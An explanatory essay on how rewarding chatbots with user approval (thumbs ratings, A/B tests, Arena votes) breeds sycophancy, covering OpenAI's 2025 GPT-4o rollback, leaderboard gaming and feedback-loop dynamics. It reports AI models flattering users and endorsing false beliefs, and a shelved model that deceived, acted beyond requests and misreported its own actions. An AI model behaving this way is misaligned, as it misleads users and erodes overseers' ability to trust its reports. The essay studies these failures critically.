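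None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, so the testers had no score to weigh against the A/B result. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* points out that sycophancy already violated the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. The safety tests that could block a release at OpenAI dealt mainly with malicious users. OpenAI launched HH because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision wrong.

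Complaints began almost at once. When one user jokingly proposed a café that served soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, which reduced the flattery. On Monday 28 April it started restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

The restored version, called GG, dated from late March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was also one of the versions Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, meant when he called recent updates too sycophantic. The company didn't want to go back further and lose GG's improvements in maths, science and coding. If the previous release has a milder form of the same fault, a company that only checks whether a new model is worse than the last one will never remove the fault.

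### How much the thumbs reward was to blame

OpenAI thinks that several changes may have combined to make the model sycophantic, with user feedback "likely amplifying the shift we saw". Hill and Valentino-DeVries make a stronger claim, reporting that teams found "the culprit" was too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. Showing how much of the sycophancy the thumbs reward caused would require comparing the model with a version trained with all the other changes but without that reward, and neither account describes such a version.

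Separate tests could miss a combined effect. In the earlier example, a flattering answer won once user feedback had more than 40% of the main reward's weight. If three changes each favored the flattering answer as much as a 15% weight on user feedback would, no single change would make it win, but all three together would equal a 45% weight, and it would win.

### Why the A/B test favoured the wrong version

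An A/B test assigns users to versions at random, so any large difference in their reactions must come from the versions. But OpenAI's test measured approval, through thumbs ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use. Training had already pushed the model to win approval, and it could have passed the test by becoming either more flattering or more useful.

Random assignment also doesn't make the raters representative. It ensures that the users of each version are alike, but the version can affect which of them leave a rating. In the earlier example, the agreeable style B beat the better style A by 10 percentage points on the share of thumbs-up. That lead is about four times its standard error, so an A/B test would show a highly statistically significant win for B.

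Measuring how many users return each day avoids the problem of missing ratings, but a rise in daily use is weak evidence that users are better off. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Times that people coming back shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to, but they might also come back because they are becoming dependent on it. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since people who were already troubled may use a chatbot more.

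Averages also hide harm to small groups. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In an A/B test with 100,000 users per version, that is about 70 people in each group. If a new version harmed all 70 and they went from satisfied to dissatisfied, overall satisfaction would fall by only 0.07 percentage points. Across ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, the same share is 560,000 people.

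Test users liked HH, but the public reaction was hostile. One possible explanation is that compliments seem sincere until a user has received many of them or seen that everyone else gets the same ones. Another is that the complaints came from a self-selected group. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say that OpenAI's "most vocal users" hated the update, and many quieter users may have continued to like it. If so, a longer A/B test might still have favoured HH, and OpenAI would have needed a reason other than unpopularity to reject it.

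### The best of 27 versions

OpenAI's engineers used user approval to train the versions and then to choose between them. Choosing this way also optimises for approval. It works like best-of-n sampling, described in the previous section, except that the company picks a whole model instead of a single answer.

Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions of a model, each of which would earn 50% thumbs-up in the long run. If each gets 1,000 ratings, the standard error of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points. The highest score will on average be about two standard errors above 50% by luck alone, so the winner will appear to earn about 53%.

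| Equally good versions tested | Average overestimate for the winner, in standard errors | With 1,000 ratings per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.9 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.8 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.4 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 3.6 points |

The company can easily fix this error by testing the winner again on new users and ignoring the first result, because any luck in the first test won't carry over to the second.

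The second test won't help if the winner was ahead because it flattered people, since the new users will like the flattery too. By the formula in the previous section, if quality and undeserved approval vary equally and independently among the versions, on average only half of the winner's lead will come from quality, however many users take part. A company that wants a better model has to choose by a measure that flattery doesn't raise.

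### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The number 27 comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a public ranking that AI companies and journalists follow closely. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from two million of these contests and found that some companies tested many private versions and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions on the main site in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a competitor that had also submitted models.

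How much a company could gain this way is disputed. In one place, the paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions; in another, it reports about 50 points from 20. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the simulation can't show what happens on the real site because the researchers chose the spread between versions arbitrarily. LMArena puts the true advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive.

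As an experiment, Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models to LMArena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. On the scale such rankings normally use, a 17-point lead means winning about 52% of the votes. LMArena replied that the scores' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise.

That is correct, but a company that can hide its lower scores still benefits from random variation in them. The margins of error were about ±20 points. If they were the usual 95% intervals, the standard error was about 10 points, and the top scorer among 27 identical copies would have scored about 20 points above its true level. The operators' smaller figure is plausible for models with more votes.

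Arena has since adopted part of the remedy. Under its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a score from private testing stays preliminary until the model has received enough new votes after its public release. Companies may still test several versions privately and withdraw those they don't want. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every score and strictly limit private versions, for example to three at a time.

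The new votes deal with luck, but the two sides disagree about whether companies should tune models to win votes at all. The Decoder quotes the operators as saying that if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". Singh and colleagues worry that companies are learning what wins on this site. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test made from Arena prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. The operators point out that the test was judged by a language model rather than by people. The result still suggests that some of what a model learns from Arena data is specific to the Arena.

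### Checks that flattery can't pass

A company can check a candidate model without using approval ratings. The simplest way is the expert audit of randomly chosen conversations described earlier. A cheaper way is to have the new model answer real requests before release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes one such method, deployment simulation. The company takes a uniform random sample of text conversations with the current model, including only users who allow their data to be used for improvement. It removes the final answer from each conversation and has the new model write a replacement. An automated grader then checks the replacements for content that breaks OpenAI's rules.

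The simulation predicted that the new model would produce forbidden sexual content in 0.07% of cases, up from 0.05%, and unacceptable mental-health responses in 0.02%, down from 0.03%. To check the method, OpenAI also simulated the current model and compared the results with its actual behavior. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.2. The calculation doesn't use users' opinions, so missing ratings and flattery can't distort it, though the grader may make mistakes. Because the method replaces only one answer per conversation, it can't show a model gradually drawing someone into a delusion.

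OpenAI used the simulation to look for forbidden content. A company could use the same method to look for sycophancy, with a grader that checks whether the model praises a weak idea or abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The company should report results by topic, because an overall average can conceal high rates of sycophancy in particular topics. Willison quotes a 2026 study in which Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of Claude conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, but much less in conversations about other topics.

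To find faults that take longer to appear, the company can keep a random group of users on the old model for a few months while the rest get the new one, then ask both groups how the model's advice turned out. It has to survey everyone it originally assigned, even people who have stopped using the product. Otherwise only people who liked the new model enough to stay would be judging it. This test is too slow to run before every release, but it can show whether the quicker checks are working.

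Finally, someone needs the authority to stop a launch because the model seems wrong, even if no test has found a fault. Because a few testers may dislike a change that most people would find helpful, the company can treat their doubts as a reason to run a new test. Suppose the testers think that a model flatters too much. Reviewers could read 200 pairs of answers from the old and new models, without knowing which is which, and mark the more flattering answer in each pair. If there were no difference, they would mark the new model's answer about half the time, with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. A result of 60% would be strong evidence that the testers were right. This might take two days, about as long as OpenAI spent monitoring HH after its release.

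The people who can block a launch should preferably not be responsible for user numbers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Some users had complained that GPT-5 was colder and said they felt they had lost a friend. A company in that position has a commercial reason to treat warmth as an improvement.

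### What OpenAI promised and later measured

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, improve its A/B tests and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, would now block a launch even when A/B results looked good. In its first statement, it had promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, a promise that is harder for outsiders to check.

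The first published sycophancy results came with GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy on a fixed set of test conversations, and its replacement scored 0.052 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophancy in a random sample of answers fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. OpenAI used A/B tests better here than in April because it examined the answers instead of counting how many users liked them.

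OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5, so the model was trained to do well on the measure. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, accepts that reducing blatant flattery is a large improvement for now, but warns that training against it may teach models to flatter in ways people don't notice. The drop in real conversations was at least as large as the drop on the fixed test, which suggests that the model hadn't just learned to handle the test questions. But if similar graders scored the training responses, the fixed test and the live answers, they could have missed the same subtle flattery in all three. A human review not used in training would be better evidence.

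Later tests covered emotional reliance, in which people come to depend on the chatbot for support. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* described new tests for this and work with more than 170 mental health experts that reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. By May 2026 the company was simulating long conversations with difficult users and grading every answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the new model did slightly worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance, though the difference was not statistically significant. A review during live experiments found no increase in bad responses, and the company released the model and promised to investigate the discrepancy. As in April 2025, the company gave more weight to results from real users than to a doubt raised in earlier testing, but this time it had checked whether the answers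 were safe.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* describes an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it internally. In September 2026, the company cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) attributes the decision to concerns researchers raised during internal testing. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked for. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) similarly reports that the model gave inaccurate accounts of its own actions.

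These reasons have no evident link to thumbs ratings or sycophancy. The decision shows that OpenAI will now cancel a major release because of how a model behaves, which its process in April 2025 was not set up to do. It is weaker evidence of what the company would do with another model like HH, which users clearly preferred and whose fault was being too charming. Deception and unauthorised actions are easier to recognise as safety problems, and there is no public sign that users had tried GPT-6.1 Astra and liked it.

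### Should thumbs ratings be a reward at all?

None of the changes OpenAI announced after the rollback would end its use of thumbs ratings as a reward. It defended the ratings by saying that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong". That is a good reason to read the conversation, but not for training the model to make thumbs-down as rare as possible, because a model can avoid complaints without fixing what went wrong.

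A company can instead use ratings only to find faults. One of OpenAI's tests for GPT-5.5 Instant uses conversations with earlier models that users had flagged for factual errors. The new model answers the same prompts, and a grading model with web access, rather than users, checks its claims. Selection bias matters much less here because the company is looking for examples of errors, not estimating how common they are. OpenAI says these conversations don't represent ordinary traffic.

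Fault-finding has a blind spot, though, because users are unlikely to report flattery that pleased them or false advice that they believed.

Dropping the reward also wouldn't remove the pressure towards sycophancy, because paid annotators can prefer agreeable answers too. Some user reactions may be fairly safe to train on. For example, Meta's small weight on hearts reduced helpfulness only slightly. GPT-5 at launch included a router, a component that selects which model answers each question. OpenAI trained it continuously on measured correctness and on user signals such as switching models and preferring one answer over another. Training a router can't produce new forms of flattery, but the router could learn to send people to the more flattering model.

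The strongest argument for caution is that a company can no longer rely on thumbs ratings to judge a model it trained on them, so it needs other evidence to decide whether to release the model. OpenAI added a reward based on these ratings in April 2025, before it had a test that could supply that evidence.

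## What happens when the cycle repeats

A bias too small to stop one release can grow as the feedback loop repeats, in four ways:

- Each round of training makes a slightly favoured style of answer more common, and the next round starts from there.
- The new model fails on different questions, so users rate a different mix of answers.
- Users whom the model serves badly leave, and their ratings disappear with them.
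- The users who stay get used to the model, and their idea of a good answer changes.

Compounding through training can happen even if every user keeps the same tastes and habits.

### How a small preference compounds

Suppose 5% of an assistant's answers are flattering, and the reward model scores a flattering answer 0.1 higher than a plain one. The company trains with the usual penalty for drifting from a reference model, at a strength of 0.5. By the formula given earlier, one round multiplies the odds of flattery by

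e^(0.1 ÷ 0.5) = 1.22,

which raises the share from 5% to 6%. What happens after that depends on which model the company uses as the reference.

| Rounds | Flattering answers if the reference is the previous model | Flattering answers if the reference is the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 6% |
| 5 | 13% | 6% |
| 10 | 28% | 6% |
| 15 | 51% | 6% |
| 20 | 74% | 6% |

If each round starts from the previous round's model, 20 rounds at a penalty strength of 0.5 have the same effect as a single round at 0.025, a much weaker penalty than the company chose.

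The growth is hard to notice at first. The first round adds one percentage point, while the fifteenth adds five. If the company checked 400 answers from each version, the difference after the first round would be smaller than its standard error of 1.6 points. Comparing the tenth version with the original would show a gap of 23 points.

The calculation assumes that flattery earns the same bonus on every question and in every round, and that each round of training reaches the best possible solution. Real training usually stops short of that, and one of Cursor's five-hour updates probably moves its model much less than a full round does in the calculation.

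The constant bonus is the most doubtful assumption, because companies retrain their reward models on new ratings. Suppose the reference is always the previous model. If users tire of flattery and the bonus shrinks by 0.01 each round, the share peaks at about 14% and then falls. If users come to expect flattery and the bonus grows by 0.01 each round, the share passes 99% by the twentieth round. With the original model as a fixed reference, the share could still reach 13% if the bonus rose to 0.5.

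In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested the choice of starting point over four rounds with a small language model. In each round, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a large reward model labelled new answers in place of people, and these labels were used to train a much smaller reward model. The small reward model agreed more closely with the large one after each round, though the improvement tapered off after the third.

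The most robust approach was to keep the labels from every round and restart the chatbot from its original version each time. When the chatbot continued from its latest version, it couldn't recover from overtraining in the early rounds. Its answers became less varied, and in the third and fourth rounds its average score from the large reward model never rose above zero. Starting from a blend of old and new versions worked better, but the worst runs still didn't recover.

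Fresh labels helped in this experiment because the large reward model's scores were correct by definition. If real users approve of flattery, pooling their ratings from several rounds will only train the reward model to favor flattery more consistently.

### Where the preference starts

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models score agreement above correction. For questions in which the user states a mistaken belief, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The endorsing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the team picked the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger groups, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others.

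If a company repeated this selection with the same rewards, the model would tend towards always agreeing with the user on some questions and always correcting them on others. The average rate of sycophancy could stay nearly flat while both changes took place.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the same person writes the question and judges the answers, because people who hold a mistaken belief will tend to prefer answers that agree with it. They haven't tested this. Product ratings always come from the person who asked the question, whereas a company can assign annotators to judge answers to other people's questions.

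Sycophancy also has sources other than training on approval. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 openly available models from five families on multiple-choice questions. Some were base models, trained only to predict text, and others had been through later stages of training. Every base model shifted towards a wrong answer when the prompt included an endorsement of it, and shifted further when the endorsement came from a professor than when it came from an unreliable source. After an objection such as "Are you sure?", base models largely kept their answers, while every model with later training gave way more often than its base model did.

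When a behaviour first appears matters for the feedback loop, because training can only make a behaviour more common if it already occurs. Deference to the user's claim is present from the beginning of training. Giving way in conversation seems to arise in the later stages, and when the user's objection named another answer, most of the trained models dropped firm answers almost as readily as uncertain ones. Yao and colleagues studied a single pass through training, so their results don't show whether further rounds would make either behaviour worse.

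### When a model learns from its own answers

Some training methods also have the chatbot imitate answers that scored well, and those answers came from an earlier version of the chatbot. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied what happens when a model's outputs re-enter its training data. In their set-up, each round adds m new examples labelled by people and k labelled by the current model. They proved that, however many rounds follow,

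total growth in bias ≤ (m + k) ÷ m × error in one round,

where the error in one round is how far the model's outputs can differ in bias from the data it learned from. If the model labels 80% of the new examples, the bias can grow to at most five times that error. If it labels half, the limit is twice the error.

The error depends on how the model chooses its outputs. Suppose that in a set of ambiguous photos of hospital workers, two thirds show nurses and the rest show doctors. A model that always picks the more likely label will call everyone a nurse, and the next dataset will contain too many "nurse" labels. A model that picks "nurse" two thirds of the time will leave the proportions unchanged.

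The experiments mostly followed this pattern. On a set of images in which half were dogs, the share labelled "dog" rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds, even though the model labelled 80% of the new images. On photos of activities in which about 70% of the people were women, the first model already labelled 90% as women, rising to 97% after 16 rounds.

Taori and Hashimoto also had GPT-2, an early language model, complete sentences for 13 rounds. They used the number of quotation marks per completion as a sign of repetitive text. When the model sampled words at random according to their probabilities, the average rose from 0.4 to 0.6. When it searched for the most probable text, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7. This exceeded the predicted limit, but the proof doesn't cover models that choose their words this way.

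None of these experiments used ratings. But a company that has its model generate several answers and trains on the best-scoring one also favours the top choice over the usual mix, so its loop is probably closer to the unstable case. The image experiment is also a warning, because more data made the classifier more accurate overall while increasing its bias towards dogs.

### A better model changes what people rate

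Suppose an early version of the assistant fails in 20,000 of its 100,000 conversations, and users rate 3% of the failures. Another 1,000 conversations contain risky personal advice, and users rate 1% of those. They rate 0.5% of the remaining 79,000. Risky advice then accounts for 10 of 1,005 ratings, or 1.0%.

The next version fails half as often and gives exactly as much risky advice. It receives only 755 ratings, so the same 10 ratings of risky advice now make up 1.3% of them. Anyone tracking the ratings would see the share of risky advice rise by a third, although such advice hadn't become more common. The reward model is also now trained on proportionally fewer plain failures and more conversations in which users may approve of bad advice.

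The same problem makes it hard to interpret a trend in rated conversations with Claude. According to *Who's in Charge?*, the share of these conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs, values or actions rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. An increase in personal conversations can't fully explain the rise, because the risk also grew within personal topics such as relationships.

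The increase roughly coincided with the releases of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it built up over months instead of jumping when the models came out. The researchers suggest that better models may have left fewer basic failures to complain about, so other kinds of conversation took up more of the sample. Users may also have become more willing to talk about their troubles, and new releases may have changed who used Claude or who rated it. The data can't separate these explanations.

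### Users who leave take their ratings with them

Suppose an assistant has two groups of users: 90,000 people, of whom 85% are satisfied, and 10,000 people, of whom 35% are satisfied. Overall satisfaction is 80%. If the second group leaves, satisfaction rises to 85% without anyone getting a better answer. The company may credit its latest model with the increase.

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) showed that this can begin with two groups that are the same size and get equally good service. In the paper's simulation, a simple classifier served both groups. Each round, 1,000 new users joined each group, and existing users left at a rate equal to their group's error rate. The company then retrained the classifier on whoever remained.

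Chance differences in accuracy left one group slightly smaller. Retraining then favoured the larger group, so more of the smaller group left. In most runs, the smaller group's accuracy dropped rapidly after about 300 rounds. By the end of one 500-round example run, that group supplied almost none of the data.

As a remedy, the team changed the training to ignore examples that the model handled well and give extra weight to those it handled worst. This doesn't require the company to know who belongs to which group. The smaller group's accuracy then stayed at about 80%.

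The researchers also tested the new training on an autocomplete tool trained on tweets in African-American English and standard American English. A thousand crowdworkers retyped tweets in one of the two dialects, rated the tool and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers then used these answers to simulate many rounds of the cycle. With the new training, median satisfaction in the African-American English group rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and retention rose from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly in the standard American English group.

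That gain in retention is larger than it looks. In this model, if retention stays constant, a group settles at

new users per round ÷ (1 − retention),

so going from 70% to 85% doubles its eventual size. But nobody in the experiment actually left. The crowdworkers answered a hypothetical question about a tool on which they had typed other people's tweets.

A remedy also has to match people's reasons for leaving. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) found that different reasons require different definitions of fair treatment. If some users leave a chatbot because it refuses their requests, making it equally accurate for every group may not keep them. A group can also disappear from the feedback data without leaving, if its members keep using the chatbot but stop rating its responses.

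### Users who stay may change

The classic model of how users change comes from recommender systems. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) simulated a user who saw five items at a time. Clicking on an item usually raised or lowered the user's later interest in it by a small fixed amount, and ignoring it had the opposite effect. They compared five recommenders over 5,000 steps. With every recommender except one that chose at random, the recommendations and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to the five items that clicks reinforced most.

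In simulation, a recommender that knew the user's interests perfectly narrowed them faster than ones that had to learn them from clicks. Even random recommendations eventually led to extreme interests, though slowly, because nothing in the simulation pulled an interest back to a normal level. That may not be true of real people. Studies of actual recommender systems conflict on whether they narrow people's views.

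A chatbot can influence beliefs as well as interests. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models a group of people who each observe some evidence and consult the same chatbot. The chatbot learns from their opinions, but they treat its answers as independent evidence. Each person therefore counts their own opinion twice, and the chatbot then learns from their inflated confidence.

If the chatbot gives each of n people's opinions a weight of a, and each person gives the chatbot's a weight of b, the group will almost certainly never settle on the truth when

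n × a × b > 1.

Above this threshold, recycled opinions grow faster than new evidence, so early mistakes persist. With 100 people, weights just over 0.1 are enough to cross it. In a larger group, though, the chatbot may give each person less weight, so the threshold isn't necessarily easier to reach.

The team also used GPT-4.1 Nano, a small language model, to simulate 100 people and the trusted authority. The authority's opinions came entirely from the group. In a run about the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the simulated people began in two camps and held almost the same opinion after 200 rounds. Language models may give in to an authority more easily than people do, so the simulation is better evidence that the process can happen than of how fast it would happen.

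### A loop can settle in a bad place

Performative prediction is the study of predictions that change what they predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) asked when repeated retraining stops changing the model, and whether the final model is good.

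One of their examples, about a biased coin, adapts easily to a chatbot. Suppose users who rarely see flattery approve of it 70% of the time. The company predicts 70% and serves more of it, and familiarity changes approval to

70% + ¼ × (predicted approval − 50%),

which is 75%. After retraining, the company predicts 75%, and approval rises to 76.25%. The steps keep shrinking, and approval settles at about 76.7%.

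At that point the reward model's predictions match the ratings exactly, and further retraining changes nothing. A company that checked only the model's accuracy would find nothing wrong, even though its product had raised approval of flattery by nearly 7 points.

Searching for the most accurate forecast would make this worse. A forecast of 90% would push approval to 80% and have a lower squared error than the stable forecast. It would be too high, but it would also make people's reactions more one-sided and so easier to predict. Predictions can therefore become more accurate because the users have changed.

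Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining is sure to settle if the data react weakly enough to the model. In symbols,

ε < γ ÷ β,

where ε measures how much the data shift when the model changes, γ measures how sharply the training loss curves, and β limits how quickly its slope can change. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, stresses that the guarantee disappears if any of the conditions fails. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the theory to more kinds of loss, but the new kinds are still convex, meaning shaped like a single bowl. The training loss of a large language model isn't convex in its internal numbers, so these results are a guide to what might happen and not a guarantee.

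Even when retraining settles, the resulting model can be bad. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which the only stable model is the worst one available. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that retraining settles more easily if some of the data don't react to the model. If half of the data don't react, retraining can tolerate twice as much sensitivity in the other half.

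### What deployed models show

The field evidence is much thinner than the theory. Qiu and colleagues examined users' messages in WildChat and found that the variety of concepts dropped suddenly after the release of some new GPT versions and stayed lower. This fits the idea that users and models reinforce each other's views. But variety sometimes increased over time, and a new version may attract different people or encourage different tasks. Users can also write about a narrower range of concepts without their beliefs becoming less varied.

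Nie and colleagues followed Meta's AI characters through at least a dozen versions. A record of successive versions is well suited to studying a feedback loop, but the main reward came from annotators, and the team kept changing the training as it found problems. Their account therefore shows that a company can notice and correct some harmful changes, but not what would have happened if user ratings had been the main reward.

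A company could isolate the loop's effect by developing two lines of models from the same starting point, one trained on its users' ratings and the other on judgements of randomly chosen conversations. It would randomly assign users to a line for several rounds. Comparing the lines would show how much of any change came from the ratings and how much from general progress or outside events. Neither the Claude ratings nor the WildChat messages allow that comparison.

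### How a small group can steer the loop

When 1% of interactions receive a rating, a person who rates everything has about 100 times the influence of an average user. Suppose 200 of an assistant's 100,000 users agree to give a thumbs-up to a certain kind of answer. They are only 0.2% of users, but adding their 200 ratings to the existing 1,000 raises the share of thumbs-up from 40% to 50%. If everyone rated, the same 200 people could move the share by about 0.2 percentage points.

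Coordinated ratings have a larger effect on uncommon topics. A subject that gets 1,000 conversations might attract only 10 ratings, so a dozen coordinated ratings would outnumber them. If the next model gives more of the answers the group likes, later rounds can build on the change without further effort from the group. Such a group might mean no harm, as when fans organise to bring back a chatbot's old personality.

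Researchers have also studied deliberate vote manipulation as a security problem, and defending against it can conflict with protecting minorities. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that an adversary can easily create a group that resembles a badly served minority, so training that gives extra weight to dissatisfied users may also favor the adversary. Limiting each account to a few ratings reduces the influence of one enthusiast but does little against 200 people who each rate once.

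### Ways to damp the loop

The simplest safeguard against compounding is to limit how far each round's model can move from the same original model. This also limits good changes, so a company will eventually want to replace the original with a newer reference model. It should treat that as a bigger decision than an ordinary release, because every later round will start from the replacement's faults. It should also keep the original so that it can test each new version against both the original and the previous version.

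Fresh random samples help with several of the problems. If the company has experts judge randomly chosen conversations and trains partly on their verdicts, part of its data no longer depends on who felt like rating. Random sampling also reduces the power of coordinated groups. If the company invites 2,000 random users to take a survey, it can expect to reach only four of the 200 organisers. The company also needs to survey some former users.

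Random variety in the answers is a less reliable safeguard. Jiang and colleagues found that choosing some items at random usually slows the narrowing of interests, but can also speed it up by helping the system discover which items reinforce themselves most. A steady supply of new items worked better. For a chatbot, this might mean regularly trying styles of answer that the current model rarely uses, and having people judge them before they enter training.

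The company can also set aside a random group of users and never train on their feedback. If ratings improve among everyone else but not in this group, the model has probably learned the habits of particular raters. This comparison won't reveal flattery that nearly everyone enjoys, and the group's tastes may shift as its members use the new models. The company can check for such a shift by showing a fixed set of old answers to new random samples of users every few months. Any lasting change in the scores must come from changes in people's tastes or in who uses the product.

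Finally, the company can track who rates. For each version, it can record the raters' topics and languages, how long they have used the product, and how often they have rated before. It can then recalculate its figures using the first version's mix of conversations. In the example with risky advice, the raw share rose from 1.0% to 1.3%, but a breakdown by type of conversation would have shown that the rate within each type hadn't changed. Recalculating doesn't correct for selection within each type, so the company still needs to repeat its random survey with every major version.
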